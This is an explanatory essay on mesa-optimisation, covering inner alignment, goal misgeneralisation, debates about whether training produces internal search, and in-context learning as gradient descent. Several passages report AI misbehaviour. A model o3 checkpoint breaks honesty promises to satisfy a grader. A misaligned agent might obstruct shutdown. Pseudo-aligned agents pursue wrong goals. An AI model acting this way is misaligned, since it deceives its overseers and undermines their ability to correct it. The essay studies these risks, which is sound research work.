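# Mesa-optimisation, and whether trained models learn an objective before they can pursue it consistently

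## What mesa-optimisation is, and the two questions it raises

Mesa-optimisation is a possible outcome of machine learning in which training, which is a search for a model that scores well, produces a model that also runs a search, with its own objective. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues coined the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They took *mesa* as the Greek for "below", the opposite of *meta*, because the second search sits one level below the first. They were concerned about safety because a developer chooses what training rewards, but nobody directly chooses what the model's search aims at, and a mismatch might show only once the model is in use. They expected mesa-optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and described their work as speculative.

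A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. The developer picks a loss function, which is high when the network's outputs are bad and low when they are good, and then usually runs some form of gradient descent. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares this to searching for the lowest point of a landscape in total darkness by repeatedly letting a ball roll a little and stopping it. The ball's position represents the parameters, and its height represents the loss. Each step replaces a parameter θᵢ with θᵢ − ε ∂J/∂θᵢ, where J is the loss and ε, the learning rate, is a small number that controls the step size. If ε is small enough, the loss falls at every step, but the ball may still come to rest in a dip that is not the lowest one. Training also responds only to scores on the training examples, so a rule that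 happens to work on those examples scores as well as the one the developer intended. Hanada gives the example of a set of dog and cat photographs in which several huskies stand in snow, where the network can learn to identify dogs by the snow. In reinforcement learning, where an agent acts in an environment and collects reward, training increases expected reward instead of reducing a loss, but it has the same weakness.

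### Optimisers and their objectives

Hubinger and colleagues use "optimiser" narrowly, to mean a system that searches internally through possibilities for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The possibilities can be outputs, plans, strategies or policies (rules for what to do in each situation), for example. Gradient descent qualifies, since it searches through parameter settings. So does a planning program that compares possible plans and picks the best.

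A system can do something well without being an optimiser. A bottle cap is very good at keeping water in a bottle, but no search goes on inside it. The optimiser is the person who designed the cap by searching through possible tools for one that held water. Hubinger and colleagues classify ordinary image classifiers with the cap, because training has optimised them for low error but they generally do not optimise anything themselves.

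A network could, however, run a search. It might predict the results of several plans and pick the one whose result scores best. There would then be two optimisers. The *base optimiser* is the training process, and its *base objective* is the loss or reward it uses to select parameters. The *mesa-optimiser* is the trained network, and its *mesa-objective* is the criterion it uses to choose between options. Hubinger and colleagues stress that the mesa-optimiser is the network itself running a search algorithm, not a small agent that has emerged inside it.

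They also state the relation formally. Let B be the base objective, M the mesa-objective and π a policy. Training looks for the parameters θ that maximise the expected value of B(π_θ), where π_θ is the policy that the network with those parameters adopts. The network adopts the policy that maximises the expected value of M(π | θ). So M affects the training score only through the policy, and two networks that behave identically in training get the same score even if their mesa-objectives differ.

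In the second half of that formula, Hubinger and colleagues openly make a large assumption, that the network finds the *best* policy for its objective. In a footnote, they also assume that search brings enough structure to give a coherent objective, but concede that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. Much of the later empirical work concerns models for which these assumptions fail.

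The *behavioural objective* is the one an observer would infer from what the system does. Formally, it is the objective we would recover through perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a flawless method for working back from behaviour to the reward behind it. Any object has a behavioural objective in this sense, but it can be uninformative, as with the bottle cap, whose objective is to behave like a bottle cap. It should be more informative for a system that really does search, because that system picks its actions to serve the mesa-objective. But an experimenter who watches only behaviour has access only to the behavioural objective, and must infer anything about the system's internals from it.

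The best-known example is biological evolution. To a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly their success at getting copies of their genes into later generations. Plants carry out heuristics that evolution has selected, while humans also plan, which lets them do things with no precedent in their evolutionary past, such as building computers. Yet people generally do not care how common their alleles are, and some decide to have no children. In the 2019 vocabulary, evolution is a base optimiser and human brains are mesa-optimisers with different objectives from evolution's. Hubinger and colleagues present this only as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that such a case can exist, and it should not be treated as stronger evidence than that.

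Their other example is closer to machine learning. An agent learns to find its way through mazes and gets a reward of 1 whenever it reaches a door. Every door in the training mazes is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, and training can't select for one over the other. In a new maze where the doors are blue and some other objects are red, the agent may walk to a blue door or, just as reliably, to a red object.

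An agent that goes for the red object is *pseudo-aligned*, meaning that its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not in every situation it could meet later. A *robustly aligned* agent would go for the door whatever its colour. Getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective is the *inner alignment problem*. The *outer alignment problem*, which comes first, is to choose a base objective that captures what the developers want.

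### Having an objective and being able to reach it

In both outcomes of the maze example, the agent finds its way through the maze. Hubinger and colleagues add in a footnote that it might instead fail to generalise at all and wander about, reaching neither the door nor the red object. Their co-author Vladimir Mikulik accounts for this possibility in *2-D Robustness*, a short note published in August 2019. He proposes splitting robustness, meaning how well a system holds up in new situations, into two measures, one for whether the system's capabilities carry over and one for whether its objective does.

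For the maze agent among blue doors, the two properties combine as follows.

| | Reaches its objective reliably | Reaches its objective unreliably |
|---|---|---|
| **Right objective (doors)** | No failure: it walks to the blue door. | Accident: it makes for the door but often gets lost on the way. |
| **Wrong objective (red things)** | Goal misgeneralisation: it walks past the door to the red object, maze after maze. | Muddle: it drifts towards red objects and often fails to reach even those. |

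In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) compare failures caused by inconsistent behaviour to industrial accidents. Their summary of the work gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. The AI causes real harm, though none of its aims called for it.

In small experiments, researchers have easily produced agents that reliably pursue a wrong objective. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies to a coin. During training the coin was always at the far end. When the experimenters moved it, the agent still ran competently to the end of the level and missed the coin. Mikulik considers this kind of failure generally the more dangerous one, because a capable enough agent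 might also be good at obstructing people who try to shut it down. Mikulik suggests that, for some systems, people might prefer total confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong objective.

This is why the order of learning matters. If a model acquires the right objective before it can pursue anything reliably, its early failures are accidents, and further gains in competence tend to remove them. If it becomes competent while its objective is still wrong, it pursues the wrong objective effectively for a time, and each gain in competence during that time may make the outcome worse. Before it becomes competent, a model with the wrong objective may look merely clumsy, so nobody notices the objective until the model improves.

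Even if both alignment problems are solved, so that the base objective captures what people want and the model's objective matches it, the model can still cause harm through incompetence. To rule that out, it must also perform well by its own objective in unfamiliar situations. Hubinger calls this capability robustness in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, a post from November 2020.

Not everyone accepts that the two properties can be separated so neatly. One commenter on Hubinger's post expected performance to rise smoothly with more computing power, data and model capacity, with no clear line between failures of capability and failures of objective. A commenter on Mikulik's note raises a more technical difficulty. If we watch a robot whose planner searches badly, and infer its objective by assuming that it plans perfectly, we will get a different objective from the one its builders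 wrote into it, and will mistake its incompetence for a strange goal. The commenter thinks this difficulty is manageable in practice, since people usually know more about a model than its behaviour and can run further tests, such as fine-tuning it (training it a little more) to see whether the failure disappears.

That seems right, but it makes the distinction depend on outside information. The distinction is most reliable when an experimenter has written down the target and can measure the distance to it, and much less reliable for a general-purpose chatbot, where it is often unclear what the target was. Mikulik already admits that the two axes in the note have no obvious grounding in measurable quantities.

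### The two questions

One question is whether training by gradient descent produces models that search internally for what scores well on an objective. Good performance cannot answer this, because the 2019 definition concerns a system's internal structure. Hubinger and colleagues thought it would be hard to tell whether a given model was a mesa-optimiser, since researchers could see little of what goes on inside networks and had no general, precise definition of an optimiser. People still disagree about where the boundary lies. One way to make progress is to look for plans inside a network directly, as *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does with an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read information off a network's internal activity, to predict which squares the agent would step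 onto and which way it would push the boxes.

The other question is whether a model first learns the right objective or the competence to pursue it. Hägele and colleagues ask whether a model becomes an optimiser faster or slower than it converges on the right objective. Researchers can try to answer this before the dispute about internal search is settled, because even a model that runs no search has a behavioural objective and can be good or bad at reaching it.

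"First" has two meanings here, and studies differ in which they measure. It can mean earlier in a single training run. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, compared checkpoints, saved copies of a model from different stages of training, from one run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 without safety training. They taught some copies of each checkpoint that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's outputs, rewards finishing the task, and taught other copies that it rewards honesty. Then they counted how often each copy broke an explicit promise of honesty to finish a task. At the early checkpoint, the rates were 40% for the first group and 24% for the second. At the late checkpoint they were 87% and 9%, so the model's behaviour had come to depend more on what it believed the grader rewards.

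"First" can also mean "at a smaller model size", as it does in the experiment at the centre of the dispute. Hägele and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to imitate a simple optimiser step by step, at sizes from about 47 thousand to 5 million parameters. As size increased, systematic error fell faster than inconsistency. They interpret this to mean that the models learn the right objective before they become reliable optimisers.

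The two meanings can give different answers, because a fully trained small model is not the same as a large model early in training. The larger finished models in a family might have better objectives than the smaller ones and be only slightly more consistent, even if each model, during its own training, became competent at pursuing a cruder objective before it learned the right one. A developer who wants to know whether a model will pass through a dangerous stage during training needs measurements taken during the run. Comparisons across sizes are more useful for predicting what the next, larger model will be like.

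## Arguments about whether training produces optimisers

When Hubinger and colleagues introduced mesa-optimisation, they deliberately gave theoretical reasons to expect it instead of examples. They thought getting a 2019 system to produce a mesa-optimiser would probably require an artificial set-up. They also accepted that search does not help a network with many tasks. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network that has learned them gains nothing by comparing moves. The dispute is about how many tasks do benefit from search, and whether gradient descent would find a network that searches even for those.

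### Reasons to expect search

One argument that training may produce optimisers is that search copes well with varied situations. For a network that relies on ready-made rules, training has to find rules that work in every situation the network might meet, and gradient descent can correct a bad response only after the network has given it. A network that searches only needs to find a good action for its current situation, and it can do this even if that situation never came up in training. In 2019, the best chess, Go and shogi programs combined learned heuristics with a hand-written tree search, which follows possible moves and replies several steps ahead. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like one to play chess well.

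Another argument is that a search procedure is a compressed policy. The list of turns needed to get through a large maze is long, but a general procedure for solving mazes is short. If training favours short programs strongly enough, it might produce a network that can solve any maze, even if that network was trained on only one. Compression helps only when the task has structure to exploit, so it doesn't help a network that has to learn random labels.

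Another reason to expect training to produce optimisers is that people plan. A network that predicts what people do may need to reason about planning, and it could use the same computations to make its own plans. This would apply to any model trained on data that people produced. Hanada accepts the general argument about variety and extends it to next-word prediction, the task developers first train language models on.

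The network must also be able to represent a search algorithm, which is more likely in larger networks because they can represent more algorithms. Memory also helps, because a network that can store intermediate results has more time to finish a computation. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger still expected training to produce search, because search generalises well and is relatively simple.

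### A toy model of the trade-off

Hubinger and colleagues express the argument about variety as a formula. They measure optimisation in bits. Each bit halves the set of policies under consideration, so selecting one policy from 1,024 takes ten bits. Guaranteeing a given level of performance requires a minimum number of bits, which can come from training or from the network's own search when it runs.

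Suppose an environment consists of N different instances, and each needs a completely different policy. The base optimiser has P bits to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Let x be the number of bits of optimisation that the network itself performs in each instance, and let f(x) be the number of bits that training must spend to get a network capable of that. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning the network's ready-made responses. This tuning has to cover all N instances, so each instance gets (P − f(x))/N. The network's own search does not have to be shared out in this way, because the network can direct all x bits at the instance it faces. The best amount of search is then

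x* = argmax [ (P − f(x))/N + x ], subject to f(x) ≤ P,

where "argmax" means the value of x that makes the expression in brackets largest.

The formula does not specify f. Suppose, for example, that P = 100 and f(x) = x², so that each extra bit of search uses more of P than the last. The derivative of the expression is then 1 − 2x/N, which is zero at x = N/2. Because x² cannot exceed 100, x cannot exceed 10.

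| Instances (N) | Best x | Bits per instance from tuning | Total bits per instance | Total if the network never searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

With two instances, search adds little. With twenty, the best choice is to devote the whole training budget to search, which gives twice as many bits per instance as tuning alone. More variety therefore favours search, while more training reduces its share of the total. If the training budget P rises to 400 and the number of instances N stays at 20, the best x is still 10, so search supplies 10 bits per instance. Tuning now supplies another 15, which leaves search with only 40% of the total.

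Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes many questionable simplifications. The result depends on at least these assumptions:

- Each instance needs a completely distinct policy. In practice one heuristic often serves many instances, which makes tuning more valuable than the formula allows.
- The cost f(x) is the same whatever N is. Their justification is that a search algorithm looks much the same in any environment, though they concede that this is only approximately true.
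- N has a definite value. They admit that it is vague, since we can divide an environment into instances at several levels of detail.
- Search costs nothing to run. A footnote recognises that the network's computing power puts a ceiling on x, but below that ceiling the formula includes no running cost.
- A bit of tuning and a bit of search are worth the same, and we can simply add them.
- Training actually finds the best x.

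The choice of f also matters. With f(x) = x², a small amount of search takes very few bits. Suppose instead that any search takes a fixed 30 bits in addition to x². With ten instances, the network then does slightly better without search (10 bits against 9.5), so the best x drops from 5 to 0. With twenty instances, search is still better, and the best x is about 8.4. Under this assumption, increasing variety has no effect on the amount of search at first, then produces a lot of it at once.

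If the model is roughly right, developers could make mesa-optimisers less likely by training many narrow systems instead of one general one, as Hubinger and colleagues suggest. Developers of general-purpose language models do the opposite and train one system for many tasks.

### Reasons to doubt it

Hubinger and colleagues themselves raise a closely related difficulty, which they call *reachability*. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it can find a network that performs search only if performance improves along almost the whole path to it. But parts of a search algorithm may be useless on their own. For example, listing possible moves doesn't help a network play better if it can't rate them.

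Some evidence comes from graph search, the task of finding a route between points joined by links. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports that transformers can learn this task from the right training examples, and traces almost all of the trained models' answers to one algorithm, called path-merging. But on larger graphs the models struggled whatever their size, even when they could write out intermediate steps. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a theoretical account of how transformers can implement and learn depth-first search, which follows one route until it hits a dead end and then backs up. Gradient descent can therefore produce at least some search algorithms. However, the right answer in these tasks is itself the result of a search, so they are much weaker evidence about whether a network would start searching because it helps with something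 else.

Computation time is another reason training might not produce optimisers. Search takes computation each time the network runs, while heuristics need most of their computation in advance. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect any penalty on running time to favour heuristics. They also thought that for many models of 2019, which used far more computation in training than in use, it was generally better to do most of the optimising during training.

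*Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) explains why transformers make search harder still. Information passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps can go into one prediction. A layer also cannot pass information back to itself, so if a search needs to evaluate positions at five different stages, the network has to learn five separate copies of the evaluation. Search then loses most of the advantage of being a short program. These limits apply to a single prediction. A model that writes out its reasoning can read its own earlier steps, which gives it a kind of memory that the network alone lacks.

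Ivan Vendrov goes further and disputes the compression argument itself in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). The shortest program for a task is often a search, but only if running time doesn't matter. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but it is extremely slow. Gradient descent works with a fixed amount of computation, which might be fifty sequential steps of 100 million multiplications and additions each. If the network spends some of that on search, it has less for running a better policy directly. Vendrov sees little sign that gradient descent prefers short programs strongly enough to make up for this.

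This also weakens the analogy with evolution. Evolution has to fit the instructions for a brain into DNA, which favours compact designs, but gradient descent sets each parameter directly. Hubinger and colleagues noted this difference in 2019. Vendrov makes an exception for tasks with few regularities for heuristics to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes, where a network might well learn to search. Hägele and colleagues add a more abstract doubt, that exact optimisers have "measure zero" among all possible dynamical systems, though this bears more on whether models learn an objective before they can pursue it consistently.

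I find Vendrov's objection convincing against the example of a maze solver emerging from training on a single maze. I find it less convincing against the argument from variety, which doesn't depend on the assumption that training favours short programs.

### What should count as an optimiser

Part of this disagreement is about what "search" means. In the comments on Vendrov's post, the researcher John Wentworth objects that search is any general method that takes an objective from a broad class and returns something that scores well on it, even if the method doesn't list options and score them. People solving hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies, and Wentworth counts that as search. Vendrov replies that considering a few dozen possibilities is not very search-like, and points to Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves a set of equations exactly without trying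 candidates.

Abram Demski had drawn a related distinction in *Selection vs Control* (2019). A *selection* process, such as gradient descent, can generate many options, get feedback on each and keep the best. A *control* process, such as a thermostat or a heat-seeking missile, gets only one attempt and has to steer as it goes. The missile may track its target with a simple model of the world, but if it steers by fixed formulae, it doesn't search through options, so it has no objective in the 2019 sense. The categories can overlap. A chess program is a controller because it has to play each game well at the first attempt, but it chooses its moves by selection.

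Demski later applied the distinction to trained networks, calling the two types *mesa-search* and *mesa-control*. The 2019 definition covers only mesa-search, and Demski doubts that this is obviously the right choice. The definition excludes bottle caps, but also anything like a plant, which achieves complicated things in a complicated environment without an explicit target. A mesa-controller could also be badly misaligned, though Demski would not expect it to explicitly plan a betrayal in advance.

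On AXRP, Hubinger defends the narrow definition by arguing that search makes the objective important. When a system picks its output from a large space of possibilities, the criterion it uses greatly influences what happens, so we should want it to be good. A commenter on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* is less sure that the distinction between search and control means much, since one can solve many problems exactly, and also expects some internal searches to be harmless.

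### Heuristics that optimisation has shaped

A third possibility is that networks do something in between. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from a 2022 research training programme, compares a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. The grandmaster has no time to search through a tree of moves and relies on heuristics instead. Those heuristics come from years of play, much of it spent searching through such trees, so the chosen move approximates the result of a search.

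The writers expect current networks to work roughly as collections of overlapping heuristics, each doing part of what a search would do. They cite AlphaGo Zero, a Go program whose network has a rating of 3,055 without its tree search, which they put above the best human players. They acknowledge that this result doesn't settle whether the network simulates moves internally or has very good heuristics. But it shows that a network can play strongly without an external search, so strong play is poor evidence of an internal one.

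On this view, models become mesa-optimisers gradually. GPT-2 may have done a little mesa-optimisation, GPT-3 somewhat more and GPT-4 more again. This would give researchers time to study mesa-optimisation, but a general test for it would be hard to design because the heuristics might differ from one task to the next.

Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs*, describes a similar range for goals. At the "clean" end, a system has a distinct goal and a separate, general ability to pursue whatever goal it has. At the "messy" end, its apparent goal emerges from a tangle of local habits and impulses. Carlsmith expects varied environments to favour explicit reasoning, and pressure to act quickly in a narrow range of environments to favour heuristics. A bond trader with good instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade, although the same instincts might fail in cryptocurrency markets. The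 trade-off is the same as in the toy model, except that it now includes running time. A messy system may have no separate objective to learn before or after its competence.

If the definition is broadened to include any learned process that adapts to its circumstances and steers towards an outcome, then every generally capable model is a mesa-optimiser. Asking whether training will produce mesa-optimisers is then just asking whether it will produce capable models. Even some simple systems whose objectives hardly anyone worries about, such as image classifiers, might qualify. NicholasKees and janus point out that an image classifier reduces a huge range of possible pictures to a single label, which looks like optimisation if we require only that a computation converges on a small target.

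Researchers also use the term "mesa-optimisation" for narrower processes. *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, by von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, applies it to a learned process that runs while a transformer computes its output. Researchers also disagree about whether such a process can be given a different objective.

### What would count as evidence

To show that a network performs mesa-search, a researcher has to look inside it. The strongest evidence would be internal representations of several options, an evaluation of each, and a choice that depends on those evaluations. If the researcher changed one evaluation, the choice should change accordingly. Researchers have looked for evidence of this general kind in networks that play Sokoban and chess.

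Probes can provide only part of the evidence about whether a trained network is an optimiser. NicholasKees and janus discuss a study in which researchers trained probes to read concepts such as "king safety" from the chess program AlphaZero. Such a probe might instead be detecting the number of pieces on the board, which is strongly correlated with king safety. Even if the network contains the information, it may not use it. Altering the network's internal activity and observing the effect is a better test, but it is hard to make a network treat the king as safe without disturbing other things it represents.

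Failing to find search in a network is weak evidence that the network does no search. A chess network might search over threats it needs to deal with rather than moves, or represent groups of pieces as single units. A probe designed to find candidate moves would then miss the search.

Mesa-control is easier to test because its definition concerns what a system achieves. An experimenter can fix the network's parameters, start it from many different situations, disturb it along the way and see whether it still reaches the same outcome. But the result depends on some of the experimenter's choices. Demski points out that a controller follows only one path, so the experimenter has to decide which other paths it could have taken and what an unoptimised system would have done. If the controller doesn't represent its objective anywhere, the experimenter also has to infer it.

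The heuristics view makes testable predictions. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts that a general-purpose language model will use different internal circuits for chess and Go, even though the same tree search could play both. It also predicts that a network trained on small versions of the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, will learn heuristics instead of a standard solution such as dynamic programming. Dynamic programming works out the best choice for smaller limits and builds up from there. One commenter disagrees and expects a network to learn the standard solution if it has more layers than the largest weight. A participant defending the post replied that such a finding would change their view of mesa-optimisation quite a bit.

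## Networks that learn from examples in their input

Language models often do better at a task when the prompt contains a few worked examples, although their parameters stay fixed. This is called in-context learning. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a trained transformer does this by running gradient descent on the examples during its forward pass, the single run from input to output. If so, training by gradient descent has produced a network that itself performs gradient descent, which the paper calls a mesa-optimiser. The evidence comes from small transformers that solve regression problems, where the calculation is simple enough to write out in full.

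### One step of gradient descent in one layer

Suppose the input contains n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a test input x_test, and that y = wx for some weight w, which differs from task to task. The network has to work out w from the pairs and predict the missing y. The squared-error loss of a guess w is

L(w) = (1/2n) Σ (w xᵢ − yᵢ)²

and its derivative is (1/n) Σ (w xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ. At w = 0 the derivative is −(1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ, so one step of gradient descent with step size η moves the weight from 0 to (η/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction is then

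ŷ = (η/n) Σ yᵢ xᵢ x_test.

For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a test input of 3 and a step size of 0.4, the sum Σ yᵢxᵢ is 2 + 8 = 10. The learned weight is therefore (0.4/2) × 10 = 2, and the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6. This is correct because both pairs follow y = 2x.

One attention layer can compute the same thing. Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input. Each position has a *key* and a *value*, and the position receiving information has a *query*. The layer multiplies the query by each key to get a score, then adds up the values, weighted by their scores. In the example, using x_test as the query, the xᵢ as the keys and the yᵢ as the values gives scores of 3 and 6. The weighted sum is 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30, and multiplying by η/n = 0.2 gives 6 again.

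This is *linear* attention. Most transformers use softmax attention, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to 1. With the same keys and values, it would return a weighted average of 2 and 4, here about 3.9, so the network would need additional components to produce 6.

The step size of 0.4 also suits this particular example. If the pairs are (1, 2) and (3, 6), which follow the same rule, the layer learns a weight of 4 and predicts 12. A single step of fixed size works well only when the inputs are about the size that the step was chosen for.

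More layers can take more steps. Each layer can change the data passing through it, although the network's parameters stay fixed as it runs. Lowering each yᵢ by Δw xᵢ has the same effect on the errors as raising w by Δw. With a step size of 0.2, the first layer learns a weight of 1 and reduces the targets from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2. The second layer fits these new targets and adds 0.5 to the weight. The third adds 0.25, and further layers bring the weight closer to 2.

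### Do trained networks do this?

Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training finds the parameters that let a layer perform gradient descent. They trained single linear attention layers on a stream of random regression tasks without repeating any. Each task usually had ten examples and ten input dimensions. The researchers compared each trained layer with one whose parameters they had set by hand to perform one step of gradient descent, using the best step size they could find.

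On 10,000 new tasks, the trained layer and the hand-set one made almost the same predictions and responded almost identically to changes in the test input. Two different algorithms could still match this closely, so the researchers also compared the parameters. Doubling one of a layer's matrices and halving another leaves its output unchanged. After correcting for such rescaling, they found that the trained parameters matched the hand-set ones. A layer with the average of the two sets of parameters performed as well as either. On inputs larger than any in training, the trained layer's error grew just as the error of gradient descent did. Together, these results are unusually direct evidence of which algorithm a single linear layer has learned.

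*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proves that, when inputs and weights are drawn from normal distributions, such a layer reaches its lowest possible training loss by performing one step of *preconditioned* gradient descent. This means it uses different step sizes in different directions, with larger steps where the inputs vary less. If there are n examples and the inputs have variance 1 in all d directions, the step sizes all equal n/(n + d + 1). With two examples and one dimension, the best step size is 0.5. With more examples it approaches 1, because the average of the squared inputs becomes more predictable and a smaller step is less necessary.

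Ahn and colleagues' theorem identifies the lowest point of the loss landscape, but doesn't establish that training reaches it. They cite a separate 2023 proof that training does so for a single layer. Their results for deeper networks are weaker. With two layers, they find the best parameters only within a restricted family. With more layers, they show that certain *critical points*, where the landscape is flat, correspond to several steps of preconditioned gradient descent. A critical point need not be the lowest point, but their experiments with three layers suggest that the ones they found may be.

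### Deeper networks do something faster

In the 2022 experiments, networks with more than one linear layer no longer matched plain gradient descent, and generally did better than the same number of gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step so that the error shrinks at a more even rate in all directions. For five layers, this required ten extra adjustable numbers, and averaging the trained and hand-set parameters now made the loss worse. The agreement was also weaker for softmax attention. These results are good evidence that deeper networks improve their predictions step by step, but weaker evidence about exactly which algorithm they use.

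Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that the algorithm is closer to Newton's method. The version they use solves a regression problem by improving an estimate M of the inverse of S = Σ xᵢ²:

M_new = 2M − M S M.

For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), S is 5, so M should approach 0.2. Starting from 0.1, M goes to 0.15, 0.1875 and 0.1992. The relative error is squared at each step, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/16 to 1/256, whereas in the earlier example of gradient descent it halved. Multiplying M by Σ yᵢxᵢ = 10 gives the weight, which approaches 2. With more than one input dimension, S and M are matrices, but the formula is the same.

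Fu and colleagues trained a standard 12-layer softmax transformer on problems with 20 dimensions and up to 40 examples. For each layer, they trained a new readout to turn the layer's internal state into a prediction, then looked for the number of steps of Newton iteration and of gradient descent that best matched that prediction. From about the third layer to the ninth, each layer advanced the prediction by roughly three Newton iterations. Gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to make the same progress, including hundreds of steps to match some individual layers.

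They then made the inputs vary 100 times as much in half of the directions as in the other half. This is hard for gradient descent because a step size small enough for the high-variance directions is far too small for the others. The transformer still did about as well as 21 Newton iterations, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps.

Fu and colleagues claim that the network approximates some *second-order* method, meaning one that uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. They don't claim that it runs exactly this version of Newton's method, because another fast method, BFGS, matches the layers in a similar way. They also prove that a transformer with k + 8 layers can perform k Newton iterations. But that construction performs one iteration per layer and the trained network about three, so the network must work differently from the construction. Fu and colleagues also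 note later work in which a variant of gradient descent achieves second-order speed, so their disagreement with von Oswald and colleagues is smaller than it looks.

### Learning from next-token prediction

All these networks were trained directly on regression, so it isn't surprising that they learned a regression algorithm. Language models are trained only to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained transformers to predict the next vector in a sequence. In the simplest version, each vector is the previous one multiplied by a matrix, plus noise. The matrix is fixed within a sequence but new for each one, so a network can't succeed by memorising it.

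Single linear layers again learned one step of gradient descent almost exactly, this time on the loss for predicting each element from the one before. Standard softmax transformers learned a two-stage method. The first layer copied each element next to its successor to form the pairs needed for regression, and later layers gradually improved the prediction. As sequences got longer, the errors of networks with three and seven layers fell almost exactly as they did for a hand-designed algorithm run for three and seven steps. The researchers had tuned that algorithm for its own performance, not to imitate the networks. When the vectors had enough dimensions, the researchers could also replace any one softmax layer after the first with a linear layer and lose little accuracy.

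These transformers could then solve ordinary regression problems from examples in their input, although nobody had trained them to do so. However, because the first layer pairs every element with the next, it also pairs each answer yᵢ with the unrelated next question xᵢ₊₁. This mistake makes the error rise briefly before it falls, a pattern researchers have also seen in large language models.

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, examine when training produces this mechanism. They prove that one linear layer trained on noiseless sequences converges to one step of gradient descent if the first element of each sequence meets certain conditions. For example, it is enough for the element's coordinates to be independent, with an average of zero and finite moments (the averages of their powers). The proof assumes that the parameters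 start in a convenient pattern, but simulations from ordinary random starting points gave the same test results. If every sequence starts with the same vector of ones, the layer does not learn plain gradient descent, and the simulations suggest that it learns a preconditioned version instead.

Even when the layer does learn gradient descent, it may predict badly. If the first element comes from a normal distribution with variance σ², the prediction is on average only a fifth of the true next value, however long the sequence is. In this set-up, the rule that generates a sequence never changes the size of a coordinate, so sequences that start with larger coordinates need smaller steps. But the layer has only one step size. Training sets it to the average fourth power of a coordinate divided by the average sixth power, which is 3σ⁴/15σ⁶ = 1/(5σ²). Multiplying this step size by the average squared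 coordinate, σ², gives 1/5. If the starting vectors instead have a single non-zero coordinate of constant size, one step size suits every sequence and the layer predicts correctly.

This is a small example of a correct objective combined with poor competence. The true rule minimises the loss that the layer is reducing, but one step of a fixed size usually doesn't reach that minimum.

### Is this really an optimiser?

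The blogger nostalgebraist objects that these networks don't contain an optimiser in any useful sense. A program that can differentiate any function is different from one that only computes a particular function's derivative. The regression layer is the second type. To minimise absolute error instead of squared error, its first step would have to add up the xᵢ multiplied by the *sign* of each yᵢ, and we couldn't adjust any part of the layer to make this change while keeping the rest of the search. We could build a different layer for absolute error, but it would be just as fixed. If we call such layers optimisers, nostalgebraist argues, we can call any program an optimiser by choosing a function that is highest when the program does what it does.

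One reply is that the network runs gradient descent on a loss, so the term fits earlier usage, and that a stricter test could exclude the training process itself. This is an effective reply to people who reserve "optimiser" for systems that seek power in the world. It is less effective against nostalgebraist, because the 2019 definition requires the system to represent its objective explicitly, and the squared error is only implicit in how the layer multiplies its inputs.

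Another participant in the discussion accepts that an optimiser should be retargetable, but asks how much of a circuit we can change before we have built a new one instead of retargeting the old one. For example, a prompt or a single parameter inside the network could switch a circuit between three losses.

Nostalgebraist seems to be right about the one-layer network. The examples determine which weight is best, but the standard for "best" never changes. The result refutes the view that training could never produce an iterative optimisation algorithm. It provides much less support for the original worry, which was about systems that choose actions by their consequences. A network that minimises squared error on the numbers in its prompt has no preferences about anything outside the prompt.

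The other main doubt is whether any of this applies to large language models. Suppose a prompt gives three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word. The model already knows French, so the examples mainly tell it which task to do. It isn't obvious what would correspond to the weights or the squared error here. The regression networks, by contrast, get numbers whose role is clear, and the prompt contains everything they need to know about the task.

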